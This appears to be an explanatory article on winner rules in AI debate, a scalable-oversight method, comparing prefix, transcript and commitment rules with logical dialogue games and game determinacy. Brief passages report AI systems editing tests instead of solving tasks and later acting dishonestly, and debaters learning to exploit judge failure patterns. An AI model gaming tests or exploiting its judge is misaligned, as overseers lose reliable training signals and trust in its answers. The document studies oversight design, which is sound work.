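# Winner determination in AI debate: judging partial versus complete transcripts

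## The debate game and three ways to declare a winner

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems. Two systems, the debaters, argue about a question in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, and the judge declares one of them the winner. Developers use the verdict to train the debaters or to check an answer that one of them has given. They hope that a judge who could not have worked out the answer alone can still tell which debater has the better argument. The winner can depend on whether the judge rules on a debate still in progress, on the complete transcript, or on particular claims the debaters committed to during the debate.

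Debate is part of scalable oversight, a field that *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes as the question of how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger AI system. Ordinary training from human feedback depends on people noticing a model's mistakes. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) observes that this gets harder once the model knows more than its evaluators, because its errors become subtle and its choice of evidence can mislead. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that carries out a quantitative social science project. The project involves many small decisions and some unwritten requirements, such as not computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then analysing only the most surprising one. Even an expert would struggle to check the finished work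 directly. In a debate, the checker also hears from an opponent who gains by finding the flaw.

### The game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set out the method as a game. Its simplest version has five steps:

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
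4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who has won.
5. The payoff is zero-sum: one debater's gain is the other's loss, and each debater maximises its own probability of winning.

Irving and colleagues suggest giving the judge a simple instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Each debater picks its own answer, so neither has to lie. However, experimenters often assign one debater a wrong answer so that there is a falsehood to catch, and the honest debater is then the one defending the correct answer. Debate depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Where the claim holds, telling the truth is the best way to win, so a system that learns to win learns to tell the truth. Irving and colleagues say that whether it holds for a given judge and kind of question is an empirical matter.

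The verdict matters because it is the training signal. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model's judgments serve as the reward. One copy of a model, Alice, solves a mathematics problem, and another copy, Bob, criticises the solution. A weaker model then judges the exchange eight times. If six of the eight votes go to Alice, she receives a reward of 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25, and the training algorithm uses both rewards to adjust their shared model. The researchers use the problems' reference answers only to measure how often Alice is right, not to set the rewards.

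A wrong verdict therefore does harm beyond the debate it misjudges. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that endorsing a wrong answer teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward. This probably understates the harm of wrongful rejections in a zero-sum game, where the reward that Alice loses goes to Bob for attacking a correct answer. Models can also carry these lessons into other settings. Li and colleagues recall that AI systems in slightly misconfigured programming environments often learn to edit the tests instead of solving the task, and that some of them later behaved dishonestly in settings unrelated to code.

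Irving and colleagues note that after training, it is enough to stop once the debaters have stated their answers, so the user can get an answer without a debate. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a shorter account for general readers, calls debate "a way to get a training signal for complex goals". A method of picking winners that misjudges the occasional debate could therefore still train honest answers, provided that honesty wins often enough to be the better policy. But even a method that gets nearly every debate right could train badly if the debaters can find the few patterns on which it fails and produce them at will. Someone who runs a debate to check one particular answer has only the verdict on that debate to rely on.

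### Transcripts, prefixes and commitments

The *transcript* of a debate consists of the question *q*, the answers *a*₀ and *a*₁, and all the statements the debaters make, *s*₀, *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ₋₁. A *prefix* is the transcript up to some turn. It contains only the first *k* statements, where *k* < *n*, either because the debaters have not yet made the rest or because the judge does not see them. A *commitment* is a statement that the judge or the opponent can hold a debater to later in the debate. Every statement goes into the transcript, but it is a commitment only if the rules penalize the debater for dropping it or for its turning out false.

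A *winner rule* specifies when the judge declares a winner and which part of the debate the judge uses to decide. We model the judge as a function *J* that takes all or part of a debate and returns the name of a debater. We compare three rules.

Under the *prefix rule*, the winner is *J*(*q*, *a*₀, *a*₁, *s*₀, …, *s*ₖ₋₁) for some *k* smaller than *n*. The designer may choose *k* in advance or let it depend on an event, such as the judge feeling sure. Nothing a debater says, or would have said, after that point affects who wins.

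Under the *transcript rule*, the judge rules once, after the last statement, so the winner is *J*(*q*, *a*₀, *a*₁, *s*₀, …, *s*ₙ₋₁). The five steps above use this rule. So does the best-known theorem about debate, which shows that optimal play before a judge of limited computing power can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

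Under the *commitment rule*, a debater commits to a claim *c*ᵢ at each stage *i*, and the opponent may accept or dispute it. The winner depends on whether a disputed claim holds, *J*(*c*ᵢ), so a debater can lose at any stage because of its claim there. The judge never has to decide who argued better overall.

The protocol of Li and colleagues applies the commitment rule. Alice breaks her claim into sub-claims and says which of them are true. Suppose her claim is true if most of the published papers in an area support it, and she says that 50 out of 99 do. One mistaken paper would overturn her conclusion, so Bob can win immediately by showing that her case is too sensitive to small errors. If her case is not that sensitive, Bob picks one of her sub-claims and the debate continues on it. After a set number of steps, a human judges only the remaining sub-claim. *When Honesty is Not Enough in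 AI Debate* (2026) examines a protocol in which the commitments are probabilities. In each round, one debater reports the probability that the next bit of a long computation will be a 1. The other can end the debate by challenging one of these reports, and the judge then rules on that report alone.

### When the debate stops and what the judge reads

When the debaters stop talking and which of their statements the judge takes into account are separate questions. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) presents a mathematical model of debate in which a designer chooses a *termination condition* and, separately, the *debating incentives*. The termination condition is a set of dialogues, and the debaters stop as soon as their exchange belongs to that set. The incentives assign each debater a number between −1 and 1, based on the finished dialogue and the result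 of one check that the judge may make on the facts. The debater with the higher number wins. Software can enforce a termination condition such as a limit of *N* rounds, but a judge has to decide when the debaters are no longer saying anything relevant.

The length of a debate and how much of it the judge reads can vary independently. In a debate that always runs for six statements, the judge might read all six, only the first two, or only the claim at issue in the last two. Irving and colleagues consider a debate of 100 statements in which the human judge can follow only three at a time, through a sliding window. The debate runs its full length, but the judge never sees all of it at once. In Li and colleagues' protocol, too, the debate may well reach its natural end, but the human reads only a single sub-claim.

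The same distinction splits the prefix rule into two cases, because the later statements may not exist or may exist without the judge seeing them. The difference matters little for training if the debaters know in advance where the judge will stop reading, since nothing they say after that point can increase their reward. If they don't know, any turn could be the last one that counts, so a debater takes a risk by saving its best argument for later.

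Whether a transcript counts as complete depends on the stopping rule. Elasky and colleagues ran some of their debates in an "openings-only" form, in which the judge rules after seeing a proposed answer and a critic's initial stance. Such a transcript is complete under its own rules, but it is only a prefix compared with their longer format, which includes rebuttals. A limit on the number of rounds therefore determines where the debate is cut off, even when the judge reads the whole transcript.

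Irving and colleagues propose asking for the judge's opinion partway through a debate to see whether opinions settle as the debate goes on. Such a poll is a measurement, and it becomes a prefix rule only if the answer decides who wins.

### Where to go on vacation

Irving and colleagues explain their game with an example that also shows how much it matters where the transcript is cut off. Alice and Bob are asked where to go on vacation. They give their answers in the first two turns, and then each adds one statement.

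| Turn | What the debater contributes | Likely verdict if the judge ruled now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice answers Alaska | None: nothing yet shows whether a better place exists |
| 2 | Bob answers Bali | Bob, since Bali sounds warmer |
| 3 | Alice objects that the passport will not arrive in time for Bali | Alice, since Bali now looks impossible |
| 4 | Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks | Bob, if the trip is more than two weeks away |

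From the second turn on, the verdict changes with every statement. Under the prefix rule, a cut at turn 3 makes Alaska the winner, while a cut one turn earlier or later makes Bali the winner. Even a careful judge could reach these verdicts, because at turn 2 the passport had not come up, and at turn 3 the judge had no reason to think of expedited service.

Each of these verdicts also favours whoever spoke last, an advantage that appears in debates on other topics too. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had language models debate moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, three turns each. When the debaters spoke in sequence, the judge, also a language model, showed a significant bias towards the second speaker. The questions had no agreed answers, so the result doesn't show how many verdicts were wrong. Kovařík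 and Carey derive a similar advantage for an idealised judge who draws the correct conclusion from every piece of evidence. If one debater wants to raise the judge's final estimate φ and the other wants to lower it, whoever replies can adapt to what the other has said. Therefore max<sub>x</sub> min<sub>y</sub> φ(x, y) ≤ min<sub>y</sub> max<sub>x</sub> φ(x, y), where x is the choice of the debater raising the estimate and y is the choice of the debater lowering it. The estimate is no higher when the debater raising it chooses first than when that debater chooses second. Many experimenters therefore have both debaters speak at once in each round, so that neither gets to reply last.

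The result under the transcript rule is less clear than the table suggests, because the four turns are only the start of a debate. In the original account, the debate continues until one debater does not expect another statement to change the judge's mind and resigns, which is not the same as the point when the judge feels sure. Alice has an obvious reply to turn 4 if the trip starts in ten days, but if it starts in three months she may have none, in which case Bob wins on the completed transcript.

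A judge applying the commitment rule would ignore beaches and weather and decide only whether the passport can arrive in time. If it can, Alice loses, because she committed to the claim that it could not. The judge is more likely to get this right than the much larger question of which place is better. But Alaska could still be the better choice for a reason Alice never gave, so the rule picks out good answers only to the extent that a debater with a good answer can defend it without committing to anything false.

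The basic game already contains a commitment of this kind. Suppose that at turn 3 Alice had dropped Alaska and proposed Hawaii. Hawaii is warm and in the United States, so a judge looking for the best place anyone had mentioned might well side with her. Irving and colleagues hold that Bob should win, because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska and a debater who switches to a new line of argument has admitted defeat. Precommitment formalizes this by requiring a debater to fix a claim before the debate starts and not change it.

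Most recent experiments use the transcript rule with a debate length fixed in advance. Kenton and colleagues trained their model on debates of two or three turns, and Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, gave each debater three turns. In both cases the judge rules after the last turn. Carro and colleagues, like Rahman and colleagues before them, also ask their judges for an opinion before the debate begins. This amounts to a verdict on an empty prefix, but they use it as a baseline and it doesn't affect who wins.

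## How dialogue games in logic decide who has won

Logicians have designed two-player games of attack and defence since the late 1950s. In most of these games, the rules alone determine who has won, without a judge. This makes them useful to anyone choosing a winner rule for AI debate, because an odd verdict must come from the rule itself and not from a judge misreading an argument.

Three traditions of dialogue games decide the winner differently. In the dialogues of Paul Lorenzen and Kuno Lorenz, a player who runs out of permitted moves loses. In Jaakko Hintikka's games, the players narrow a complicated claim down to a simple one, and the winner depends on whether the simple claim is true. In argumentation dialogues, which philosophers and computer scientists have studied since the 1970s, the players give reasons for and against an everyday claim, and the winner depends on which statements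 remain unanswered or on what each player has conceded.

### Losing by running out of moves

Lorenzen proposed his games in 1958, and his pupil Lorenz developed them further. One player, the *proponent*, asserts a thesis, and the other, the *opponent*, attacks it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialogical Logic* lists one rule of attack and defence for each logical word:

| Claim | How the other player attacks it | How the speaker defends it |
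|---|---|---|
| A and B | Asks for A or asks for B | Asserts the half the attacker asked for |
| A or B | Asks which | Asserts A or asserts B |
| If A, then B | Asserts A | Asserts B |
| Not A | Asserts A | No defence exists |
| Everything is F | Names a thing | Asserts that this thing is F |
| Something is F | Asks for an example | Names a thing and asserts that it is F |

The rules follow everyday argument. Someone who claims "A and B" must be able to defend both, so the attacker chooses which one to test. If the claim is "A or B", one is enough, so the speaker chooses which to defend.

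An *atomic* sentence is one with no logical words in it. The proponent may assert an atomic sentence only if the opponent has already asserted it, so the only facts he can use are those she has conceded. Neither player can attack an atomic sentence. A player who has to move but has no permitted move loses.

Without a limit on repetition, a losing proponent could repeat the same attack forever. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialogical Logic* (2022) presents a version in which each player starts by picking a whole number, called a repetition rank, and may attack the same statement at most that many times. Every play then ends after finitely many moves. Picking a large number seldom helps, because a player who can answer an attack once can answer it again. Some logicians allow infinite plays, which need a separate rule for deciding who wins.

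Winning one play does not show that the thesis is logically valid. For example, "p and (if p, then p)" is not valid, since p may be false, but the proponent can still win if the opponent asks for the right half. He asserts "if p, then p", she attacks by asserting p, and he answers with p, which she has just granted. She then has no move left. Had she asked for the left half, he would have lost, because the rules forbid him to assert p before she has granted it. A proponent can also lose with a valid thesis. "(p and q) or (if p, then p)" is valid, but under Lorenzen and Lorenz's stricter rules he loses if he chooses to defend the left half.

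Lorenzen and Lorenz count a thesis as valid only if the proponent has a winning strategy for it, a plan that wins whatever the opponent does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that winning a play can't be the same as having a valid thesis, because anyone can check who won a finite play, but no general procedure can decide validity for formulas with "every" and "some".

A judge who applies the transcript rule in AI debate sees only one play of the game. The transcript contains the attacks Bob made and Alice's answers, but not the attacks he could have made instead. The judge therefore has to assume that Bob attacked the weakest part of Alice's case before concluding from her win that she is right. Training gives Bob a reason to do so, but if he misses a flaw, Alice can win even though she is wrong.

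### One thesis, two winners

Lorenzen and Lorenz's games come in two versions. The version that lets the proponent go back and change an answer matches classical logic, in which every statement is either true or false. The version that forbids this matches intuitionistic logic, which accepts "A or B" only when there is a proof of A or a proof of B. A proponent defending the thesis "p or not p" can always win in the classical version but not in the intuitionistic one.

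| Move | Player | Statement | What the move does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Proponent | p or not p | States the thesis |
| 1 | Opponent | Which? | Attacks move 0 |
| 2 | Proponent | Not p | Answers move 1 (he can't say p, because she has not said it) |
| 3 | Opponent | p | Attacks move 2 |
| 4 | Proponent | p | Answers move 1 a second time, which only the classical rule permits |

Under the intuitionistic rule, the proponent loses after move 3 because he has no move left. There is no defence against an attack on "not p", and he can't attack p because it is atomic. He also can't return to move 1 and answer "p", even though the opponent has now said it herself, because he may answer each attack only once, and only the latest unanswered attack, which is now move 3. This restriction is known as Last Duty First.

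The classical rule drops the restriction. If the proponent has a repetition rank of 2, he may answer move 1 again, this time with "p". The opponent can't attack an atomic sentence, and with a repetition rank of 1 she can't repeat her earlier attack. She has no move left, so the proponent wins.

The two plays are identical up to move 3. In the intuitionistic game, those four moves are a complete transcript and the proponent has lost, but in the classical game he wins with his next move, so they are only a prefix. Naming the winner from the four moves requires knowing whether the proponent's answer "not p" binds him.

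Both rules are legitimate, and each matches an established logic. Logicians have proved that the proponent has a winning strategy in the strict game exactly when intuitionistic logic can prove the thesis, and in the relaxed game exactly when classical logic can. But a win means something different under each rule. Suppose the thesis is "the passport will arrive in time or it won't". A proponent who wins under the relaxed rule has told the traveller first that it won't arrive and then that it will. His win establishes only that one of the two is true, which the traveller already knew. Under the strict rule, he can win only by choosing one of the two claims and defending it.

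People usually hold a debate to find out which answer is right, which is a good reason to bind each debater to its initial answer. For the same reason, Irving and colleagues don't let Alice swap Alaska for Hawaii halfway through. But a debater may have good grounds for thinking that one of two explanations must be correct without knowing which. Under the strict rule, that debater loses even though its claim is true.

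Last Duty First restricts answers but not attacks. The proponent can win with "not (p and not p)" even in the intuitionistic game:

1. The opponent attacks the thesis by asserting "p and not p".
2. The proponent asks for the left half, and she asserts p.
3. He attacks the same statement again by asking for the right half, and she asserts "not p".
4. He attacks "not p" with the p that she has just given him, and she has no defence.

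The proponent needs both questions to win. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes the different outcomes for the two theses to the rule that the proponent may repeat an attack but not a defence. A debate designer could similarly let debaters ask as many questions as they like but hold them to their answers.

### Letting the facts decide

In Lorenzen and Lorenz's games, nobody checks whether atomic sentences are true. Hintikka's games, which date from 1968, have much the same rules for "and", "or", "every" and "some". Each move removes a logical word, and the players swap roles when they meet a "not". But when only an atomic sentence is left, the player defending it wins if it is true and loses if it is false.

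Suppose Alice claims that every June flight to Bali is either full or too expensive. Bob picks a flight. Alice then has to say which it is, and she says it is full. The game ends there, and somebody checks whether that flight has any seats left. If Alice's claim is true, she can always win by choosing correctly. If it is false, Bob can win by picking a flight that is neither full nor too expensive, but he has to find one.

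With "p or not p", the defender never needs to revise an answer. He chooses p if it is true and "not p" if it is false. In the second case, the players swap roles and his opponent has to defend a false sentence. He always has a winning strategy, but he can't tell which one it is unless he knows whether p is true. This matters for AI debate because a true answer may have a winning argument that the honest debater fails to find.

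Hintikka's games are the closest to AI debate protocols such as that of Li and colleagues, in which a human judges only the last remaining sub-claim. The human's task is easy, but it determines the whole verdict. If the person who looks up the flight misreads the screen, the wrong player wins, however well the other one argued. Players also can't take back earlier choices, so once Alice has said that the flight is full, she can't win by showing that it is too expensive.

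### A current winner at every stage

Ordinary arguments rarely end because someone has run out of things to say. Prakken (2005), in *Coherence and Flexibility in Dialogue Games for Argumentation*, points out that players can learn new facts during a dialogue, so they can nearly always find another argument. A player who wants to stall can also challenge the premises of every argument the other side gives. Philosophers have usually said that such a dialogue ends when the opponent concedes the proponent's main claim or the proponent withdraws it. Under this rule, a stubborn player can avoid losing by talking until the other one gives up.

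Prakken's solution is a rule that names a winner at any point in the dialogue. It requires each statement after the first to reply to one particular earlier statement by the other player, either by attacking it or by surrendering to it. The rule then gives the opening claim and every attack a status:

- A statement is *in* if the other player has conceded it, or if every attack on it is out. A statement that nobody has attacked is therefore in.
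- Otherwise, it is *out*.

The current winner is the proponent if the opening claim is in and the opponent if it is out. To find the claim's status, one starts with the statements that have no replies and works backwards.

Prakken illustrates his system with an argument about a car. Paul says that his car is safe. Olga asks why, and he says that it has an airbag. She agrees that it does but objects that, according to the newspapers, airbags sometimes go off without cause. Paul replies that newspapers are unreliable on technology. That reply is in, so Olga's objection is out and Paul's airbag argument is in. Her question is therefore out, his opening claim is in, and Paul is winning. Then Olga adds that the car's top speed is very high. Paul has not answered this second objection to his airbag argument, so the argument is now out and Olga is winning, even though her objection about the newspapers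 is still out.

The debate about where to go on vacation has a simpler structure, because each turn attacks the one before it. Prakken's rule gives these results:

| After turn | Alaska (Alice) | Bali (Bob) | Passport too late (Alice) | Expedited service (Bob) | Current winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | in | | | | Alice |
| 2 | out | in | | | Bob |
| 3 | in | out | in | | Alice |
| 4 | out | in | out | in | Bob |

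In an unbranched chain of attacks, the last speaker is always winning. Suppose the chain has *n* statements. Statement *n* has no reply, so it is in. That puts statement *n* − 1 out, which puts statement *n* − 2 in, and so on back to the opening claim, which is in exactly when *n* is odd. The proponent makes the odd-numbered statements, so the proponent is winning if *n* is odd, having spoken last, and otherwise the opponent spoke last and is winning.

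From turn 2 on, these verdicts match those a careful judge was likely to give, but the rule depends only on the number of turns and requires no knowledge of passports or beaches. A designer who sets such a debate to end after an even number of turns has therefore decided in advance that Bob wins. A judge can do better than the rule only by noticing that a reply doesn't work, and has to assess the latest reply without help because the other debater hasn't had a chance to answer it.

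When the debate branches, the last speaker can still be losing. Suppose Olga raises the newspaper reports and the top speed in the same turn, and Paul answers only the point about the newspapers. He is losing because the objection about the top speed still stands. Here the judge can learn from the current winner whether a debater has dealt with every objection so far. Letting debaters raise several objections at once therefore helps if the judge may have to stop early.

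Some branching protocols lack this advantage. In one of Prakken's stricter versions, every attack must change who is winning, and the turn then passes to the player who is now losing. This keeps the players from wasting time on side issues, but it also means that whoever made the last attack is always the current winner, however many branches there are.

Even with branches, the statements made so far may not support the current winner. Prakken proves that they do in a finite dialogue without surrenders if the players have also made every counterargument that their own statements make possible. In his example of a mismatch, the proponent gives argument A, the opponent attacks it with B, and the proponent defeats B with C. The proponent is now winning, but the premises of A and C may together yield a new argument, D, that defeats A. Until the opponent thinks of D, the proponent remains the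 current winner even though his own statements count against him. In an AI debate, a strong judge reading a partial transcript might spot D unaided, but debate is meant to help judges who wouldn't.

Other researchers guard against this by applying a logic directly to the premises that nobody has challenged or withdrawn, to check whether they support the main claim. Prakken prefers to track attacks and replies, which he considers closer to how people argue. Sanjay Modgil, a computer scientist at King's College London, has built a system for persuasion dialogues that evaluates the outcome both ways.

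### Keeping a record of commitments

The philosopher Charles Hamblin, whose publications of 1970 and 1971 probably began the modern study of these dialogues, started a tradition of tracking what each player has publicly accepted in a record called a *commitment store*. *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue* (Prakken, 2006) describes the usual rules. Claiming or conceding a statement adds it to the speaker's store, and giving an argument adds at least its premises. Withdrawing a statement removes it, and asking "why?" changes nothing.

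A person can commit to a claim without believing it. For example, a defendant who knows he is guilty can still commit himself to his innocence. This makes commitment stores attractive for AI debate, because a judge can read a debater's statements but not observe its beliefs.

In what Prakken calls *pure persuasion*, the players' commitments determine who has won. With two players, the proponent wins as soon as the opponent concedes the proponent's main claim, and the opponent wins as soon as the proponent withdraws it. In *conflict resolution*, a third party can decide the winner, as when a court convicts a suspect who has always maintained his innocence. AI debate is a form of conflict resolution, so a debater can lose without conceding.

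A player's commitments can also force him to act before the game ends. In the philosopher Jim Mackenzie's system of 1979, a player may demand that his opponent resolve an obvious contradiction in his commitments, and the opponent must then withdraw one of them. Silence counts as agreement in this system, so a claim commits both the speaker and the listener until the listener challenges it. Mackenzie doesn't say who wins, so a designer would have to add a rule for that.

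Prakken describes a harsher penalty for contradictions. In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so a player can use an opponent's contradictory commitments to defeat any argument the opponent makes. If the rules also forbid players to challenge their own commitments, the opponent can prevent this only by withdrawing one of the contradictory commitments.

How freely players may withdraw statements is a harder question. If they can always do so, a player in trouble can keep trying something else, and the dispute may never end. Walton and Krabbe's *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995) studies when to hold arguers to their commitments and when to let them retract. Prakken reports that they also distinguish between what a player asserts, which he must defend if challenged, and what he concedes, which he need not.

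Rules that are too strict can make the better case lose. Prakken proves this with a formal example, which also works as a conversation about Alaska:

1. Alice says that Alaska is the best choice because it is affordable and quiet.
2. Bob asks why it is affordable, and Alice says that the flights are on sale.
3. Bob asks how she knows. Alice gives a different reason instead: friends are lending them a remote cabin.
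4. Bob objects that Alaska won't be quiet, because the flights are not on sale and full fares mean crowds.

Alice has a good answer: even if the fares are high, the crowds won't reach a remote cabin. But in giving it she accepts that the flights are not on sale, while she is still committed to saying that they are, so a rule against contradictions blocks it. If the rules also allow only moves that could change who is winning, she can't withdraw the earlier statement, because her case no longer depends on it, and she loses. A designer who wants commitments to bind should therefore let debaters withdraw claims that no longer support their case.

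### Fixed rules and a fallible judge

In all these games, the rules, or a logic behind them, determine exactly which statements count as attacks and which attacks succeed, so two people who look at the same finished play will always name the same winner. AI debate has no such rules, and Kenton and colleagues' judge can split its votes six to two on a single transcript. The judge has to work out whether expedited passport service answers Alice's objection, and may get it wrong.

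An AI debate cannot end the way Lorenzen and Lorenz's games do, with a player running out of moves, because a language model can always write another sentence. The debate has to end when it reaches a turn limit or a debater resigns.

A weakness of fixed rules is that they ignore what the statements mean. Almost any judge would dismiss the argument "You owe me 50,000 dollars since the earth is round", but Prakken admits that it could count as relevant in his system, because he defines relevance by a statement's place in the exchange.

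The players in these games also differ from real debaters. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialogical Logic* describes them as idealised agents rather than actual people. Real debaters miss good replies and may also search for loopholes. Prakken expects software with a programmed interest in winning to "explore the entire space of possibilities to avoid losing". He suggests that designers may need to write down conventions that they could leave unstated among reasonable people, such as not challenging everything. Systems trained by debate have the same interest in winning, so a rule that works when both sides argue in good faith may not work for them.

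The formal results are therefore most useful as warnings. If the last speaker has an advantage even when every move is tracked perfectly, a human or AI judge will have to overcome it. A rule that works well in theory could still fail once a judge has to decide which attacks succeed.

| Tradition | What decides the win | When | Who or what plays the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenzen and Lorenz | Which player has no permitted move left | At the end of the play | The rules |
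| Hintikka | Whether the last atomic sentence is true | When no logical words are left | The facts |
| Prakken's status rule | Whether the opening claim is in or out | At any stage | The rules, with a logic that says which arguments defeat which |
| Commitment stores in pure persuasion | Whether the opponent has conceded the main claim or the proponent has withdrawn it | As soon as either happens | The players themselves |
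| AI debate under the transcript rule | Which debater the judge thinks argued better | After the last statement | A person or a weaker AI model |

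## When a finite exchange settles the outcome

Lorenzen's limits on repetition ensure that every play of his games ends, so somebody always wins. An AI debate has no natural end, and a judge who stops one early needs to know whether the missing turns could have changed the result. Mathematicians have studied this problem for games of any length, including infinite ones.

A game is *determined* if one of the players has a winning strategy at the start. A prefix is *decided* if every possible continuation has the same winner, even if the players make mistakes. Neither property guarantees that a judge can recognise it.

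In chess, being determined, being decided and seeming certain to an observer are three different things. If we count a draw as a win for Black, chess is determined, meaning that either White can force a win or Black can prevent one, though nobody knows which. Three moves before a forced checkmate, a master can see that White has a winning strategy, but the position is not yet decided, because White may still blunder. A beginner watching the same game may feel sure of the result much earlier and be wrong.

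### Working backwards from the end

Every game with alternating turns, a maximum length and a fixed winner for each transcript is determined. The proof also shows how to find the winning strategy. Suppose Alice defends Alaska in a debate of three statements. She opens with the price or the weather, Bob picks one of two objections, and Alice replies with evidence or with mere reassurance. There are eight possible transcripts, and we suppose that we know how the judge would rule on each:

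| Alice opens with | Bob objects | Winner if Alice gives evidence | Winner if Alice gives reassurance | Winner if Alice replies as well as she can |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Flights are expensive | Alice | Bob | Alice |
| Price | Hotels are expensive | Bob | Bob | Bob |
| Weather | It may rain | Alice | Bob | Alice |
| Weather | January is cold (the trip is in July) | Alice | Alice | Alice |

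If Alice opens with the price, Bob will object to the hotels and win. If she opens with the weather, she has a winning reply to either of his objections. She therefore has a winning strategy, which is to open with the weather and give evidence if Bob mentions rain.

The same method, *backward induction*, works for any number of turns. We label each finished transcript with its winner and then move back one turn at a time. If the player whose turn it is can move to a position labelled with their own name, the current position gets that name too. Otherwise it gets the opponent's. Whoever's name reaches the start can win by always moving to positions that bear it. For three statements *x*, *y* and *z*, the proof fits into two lines, where ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every":

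- Alice can force a win: ∃*x* ∀*y* ∃*z*, Alice wins (*x*, *y*, *z*).
- Alice cannot force a win: ∀*x* ∃*y* ∀*z*, Bob wins (*x*, *y*, *z*).

The second line is the negation of the first, so one of them must be true. The second line also describes a winning strategy for Bob, in which he answers every opening with an objection that defeats all of Alice's replies.

Alice's opening about the weather gives her a winning strategy, but the prefix is not yet decided, because she could still answer the objection about rain with reassurance and lose. Once Bob has mentioned the cold in January, the prefix is decided in her favour, and a judge who stopped there would reach the same verdict as if they had read the complete transcript. But to know that it is decided, the judge would have to know how they would rule on transcripts they have not seen. A six-turn debate has a million possible transcripts if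 there are ten plausible statements per turn, and 10<sup>18</sup> if there are a thousand.

### Games that never end

Backward induction starts from the last turn, so it doesn't work for a game without one. The key question for an infinite game is whether a win or a loss must become apparent after finitely many moves.

A winning condition *W* is *open* if every winning play has a finite prefix that already guarantees the win, meaning that every play starting with that prefix is also in *W*. A condition is *closed* if every losing play has a finite prefix that already guarantees the loss. If Alice's condition is open, Bob's is closed, since he wins exactly the plays that she doesn't.

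David Gale and F. M. Stewart proved in 1953 that every game with an open or closed winning condition is determined. Suppose Alice's condition is open and she has no winning strategy at the start:

1. None of her moves can take her to a position from which she has a winning strategy, or she would have had one already.
2. After each of her moves, Bob has at least one reply that still leaves her without one. If he had none, she would have had a winning strategy before he replied.
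3. If Bob always picks such a reply, the play never reaches a prefix that guarantees Alice's win, because from there any way of playing would be a winning strategy for her.
4. Her condition is open, so she can't win in any other way, and Bob wins.

In 1975, Donald Martin extended the result to all *Borel* conditions. These are the conditions built from open ones by repeatedly swapping wins for losses and merging possibly infinite lists of conditions into one. Any rule a debate designer is likely to write down is Borel.

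The short modern proof in *Borel Determinacy* (Buffard, Levrel and Mayo, 2024) uses a second game in which the players make extra claims. The first player lists the critical positions from which he claims he could still win, and concedes the others. His opponent either accepts the list or challenges one position on it, in which case they must play towards that position. The opponent's choice settles whether an infinite play will meet the original condition. A winning strategy in the second game yields one in the original. These extra claims resemble the commitment rule, and they let a prefix settle a question about an endless play.

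Some infinite games are not determined, meaning that neither player has a winning strategy. Mathematicians can construct winning conditions for such games using the axiom of choice, which allows them to make infinitely many arbitrary selections at once. The construction does not produce a rule that a judge could apply, so it is not a problem for AI debate.

In logic, it matters whether a game is determined, meaning that one of the players has a winning strategy. In 1992, the logician Andreas Blass published work that treats each claim as a game, possibly an infinite one, and counts the claim as true if its defender has a winning strategy. As in Hintikka's games, the players swap roles at a "not". A defender of "A or not A" who has to choose one of the two games at the outset can be sure of winning only if A is determined. But a defender who may play both games side by side, and needs to win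 only one, can always succeed by copying the opponent's moves from each game into the other. A chess novice can use the same trick against two grandmasters, playing White against one and Black against the other and passing on their moves. The novice can't lose both games, but learns nothing about which side is better.

### What a judge can conclude from a prefix

*Message Exchange Games in Strategic Contexts* (Asher, Paul and Venant, 2016) applies the theory of infinite games to conversations between people with opposing goals, such as political debates and cross-examinations. In a message exchange game, two players take turns, and each turn is a finite series of moves such as answering a question or correcting a claim. The moves create public commitments. The model also records who made each move, because it matters, for example, whether a witness or a prosecutor mentions a bank account.

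A party called the Jury, which may be the jury in a court or the voters in an election, evaluates the conversation without taking part. A winning condition is a set of infinite conversations. A conversation that ends is treated as an infinite one in which both players agree to stop and then repeat a stop signal forever.

Their examples include goals of several types:

| Player | Goal | Winning condition | What a prefix can decide |
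|---|---|---|---|
| A job candidate who has proved an important theorem | Mention the theorem once | Open | A win |
| Bronston, a witness facing questions about Swiss bank accounts | Never commit himself to having had an account or to not having had one | Closed | A loss |
| Bill Clinton's 1992 presidential campaign | Keep returning to the economy | Neither | Nothing |
| A negotiator | Reach an agreement that the other side never takes back | Neither | Nothing |

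The candidate wins as soon as she mentions her theorem. When the prosecutor asked Bronston whether he had ever had an account, he replied, "The company had an account there for about six months, in Zurich." No number of such replies can make his success certain, since he might admit to an account in his next answer, but a direct answer would immediately make his failure certain.

Clinton's goal, if we take it literally, is to return to the economy infinitely often. No prefix of the transcript can settle whether he achieves this, because after any prefix he might keep returning to the subject forever or never mention it again.

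The type of condition determines when the result is known, not how hard it is to win. If the players may say whatever they like, the first three goals are easy, because a player can mention the theorem at once, never answer directly, or bring up the economy on every turn. The negotiator has no winning strategy, because the other side can always go back on its word. A debater can likewise withdraw a concession, so a concession settles a debate only if the rules make it binding.

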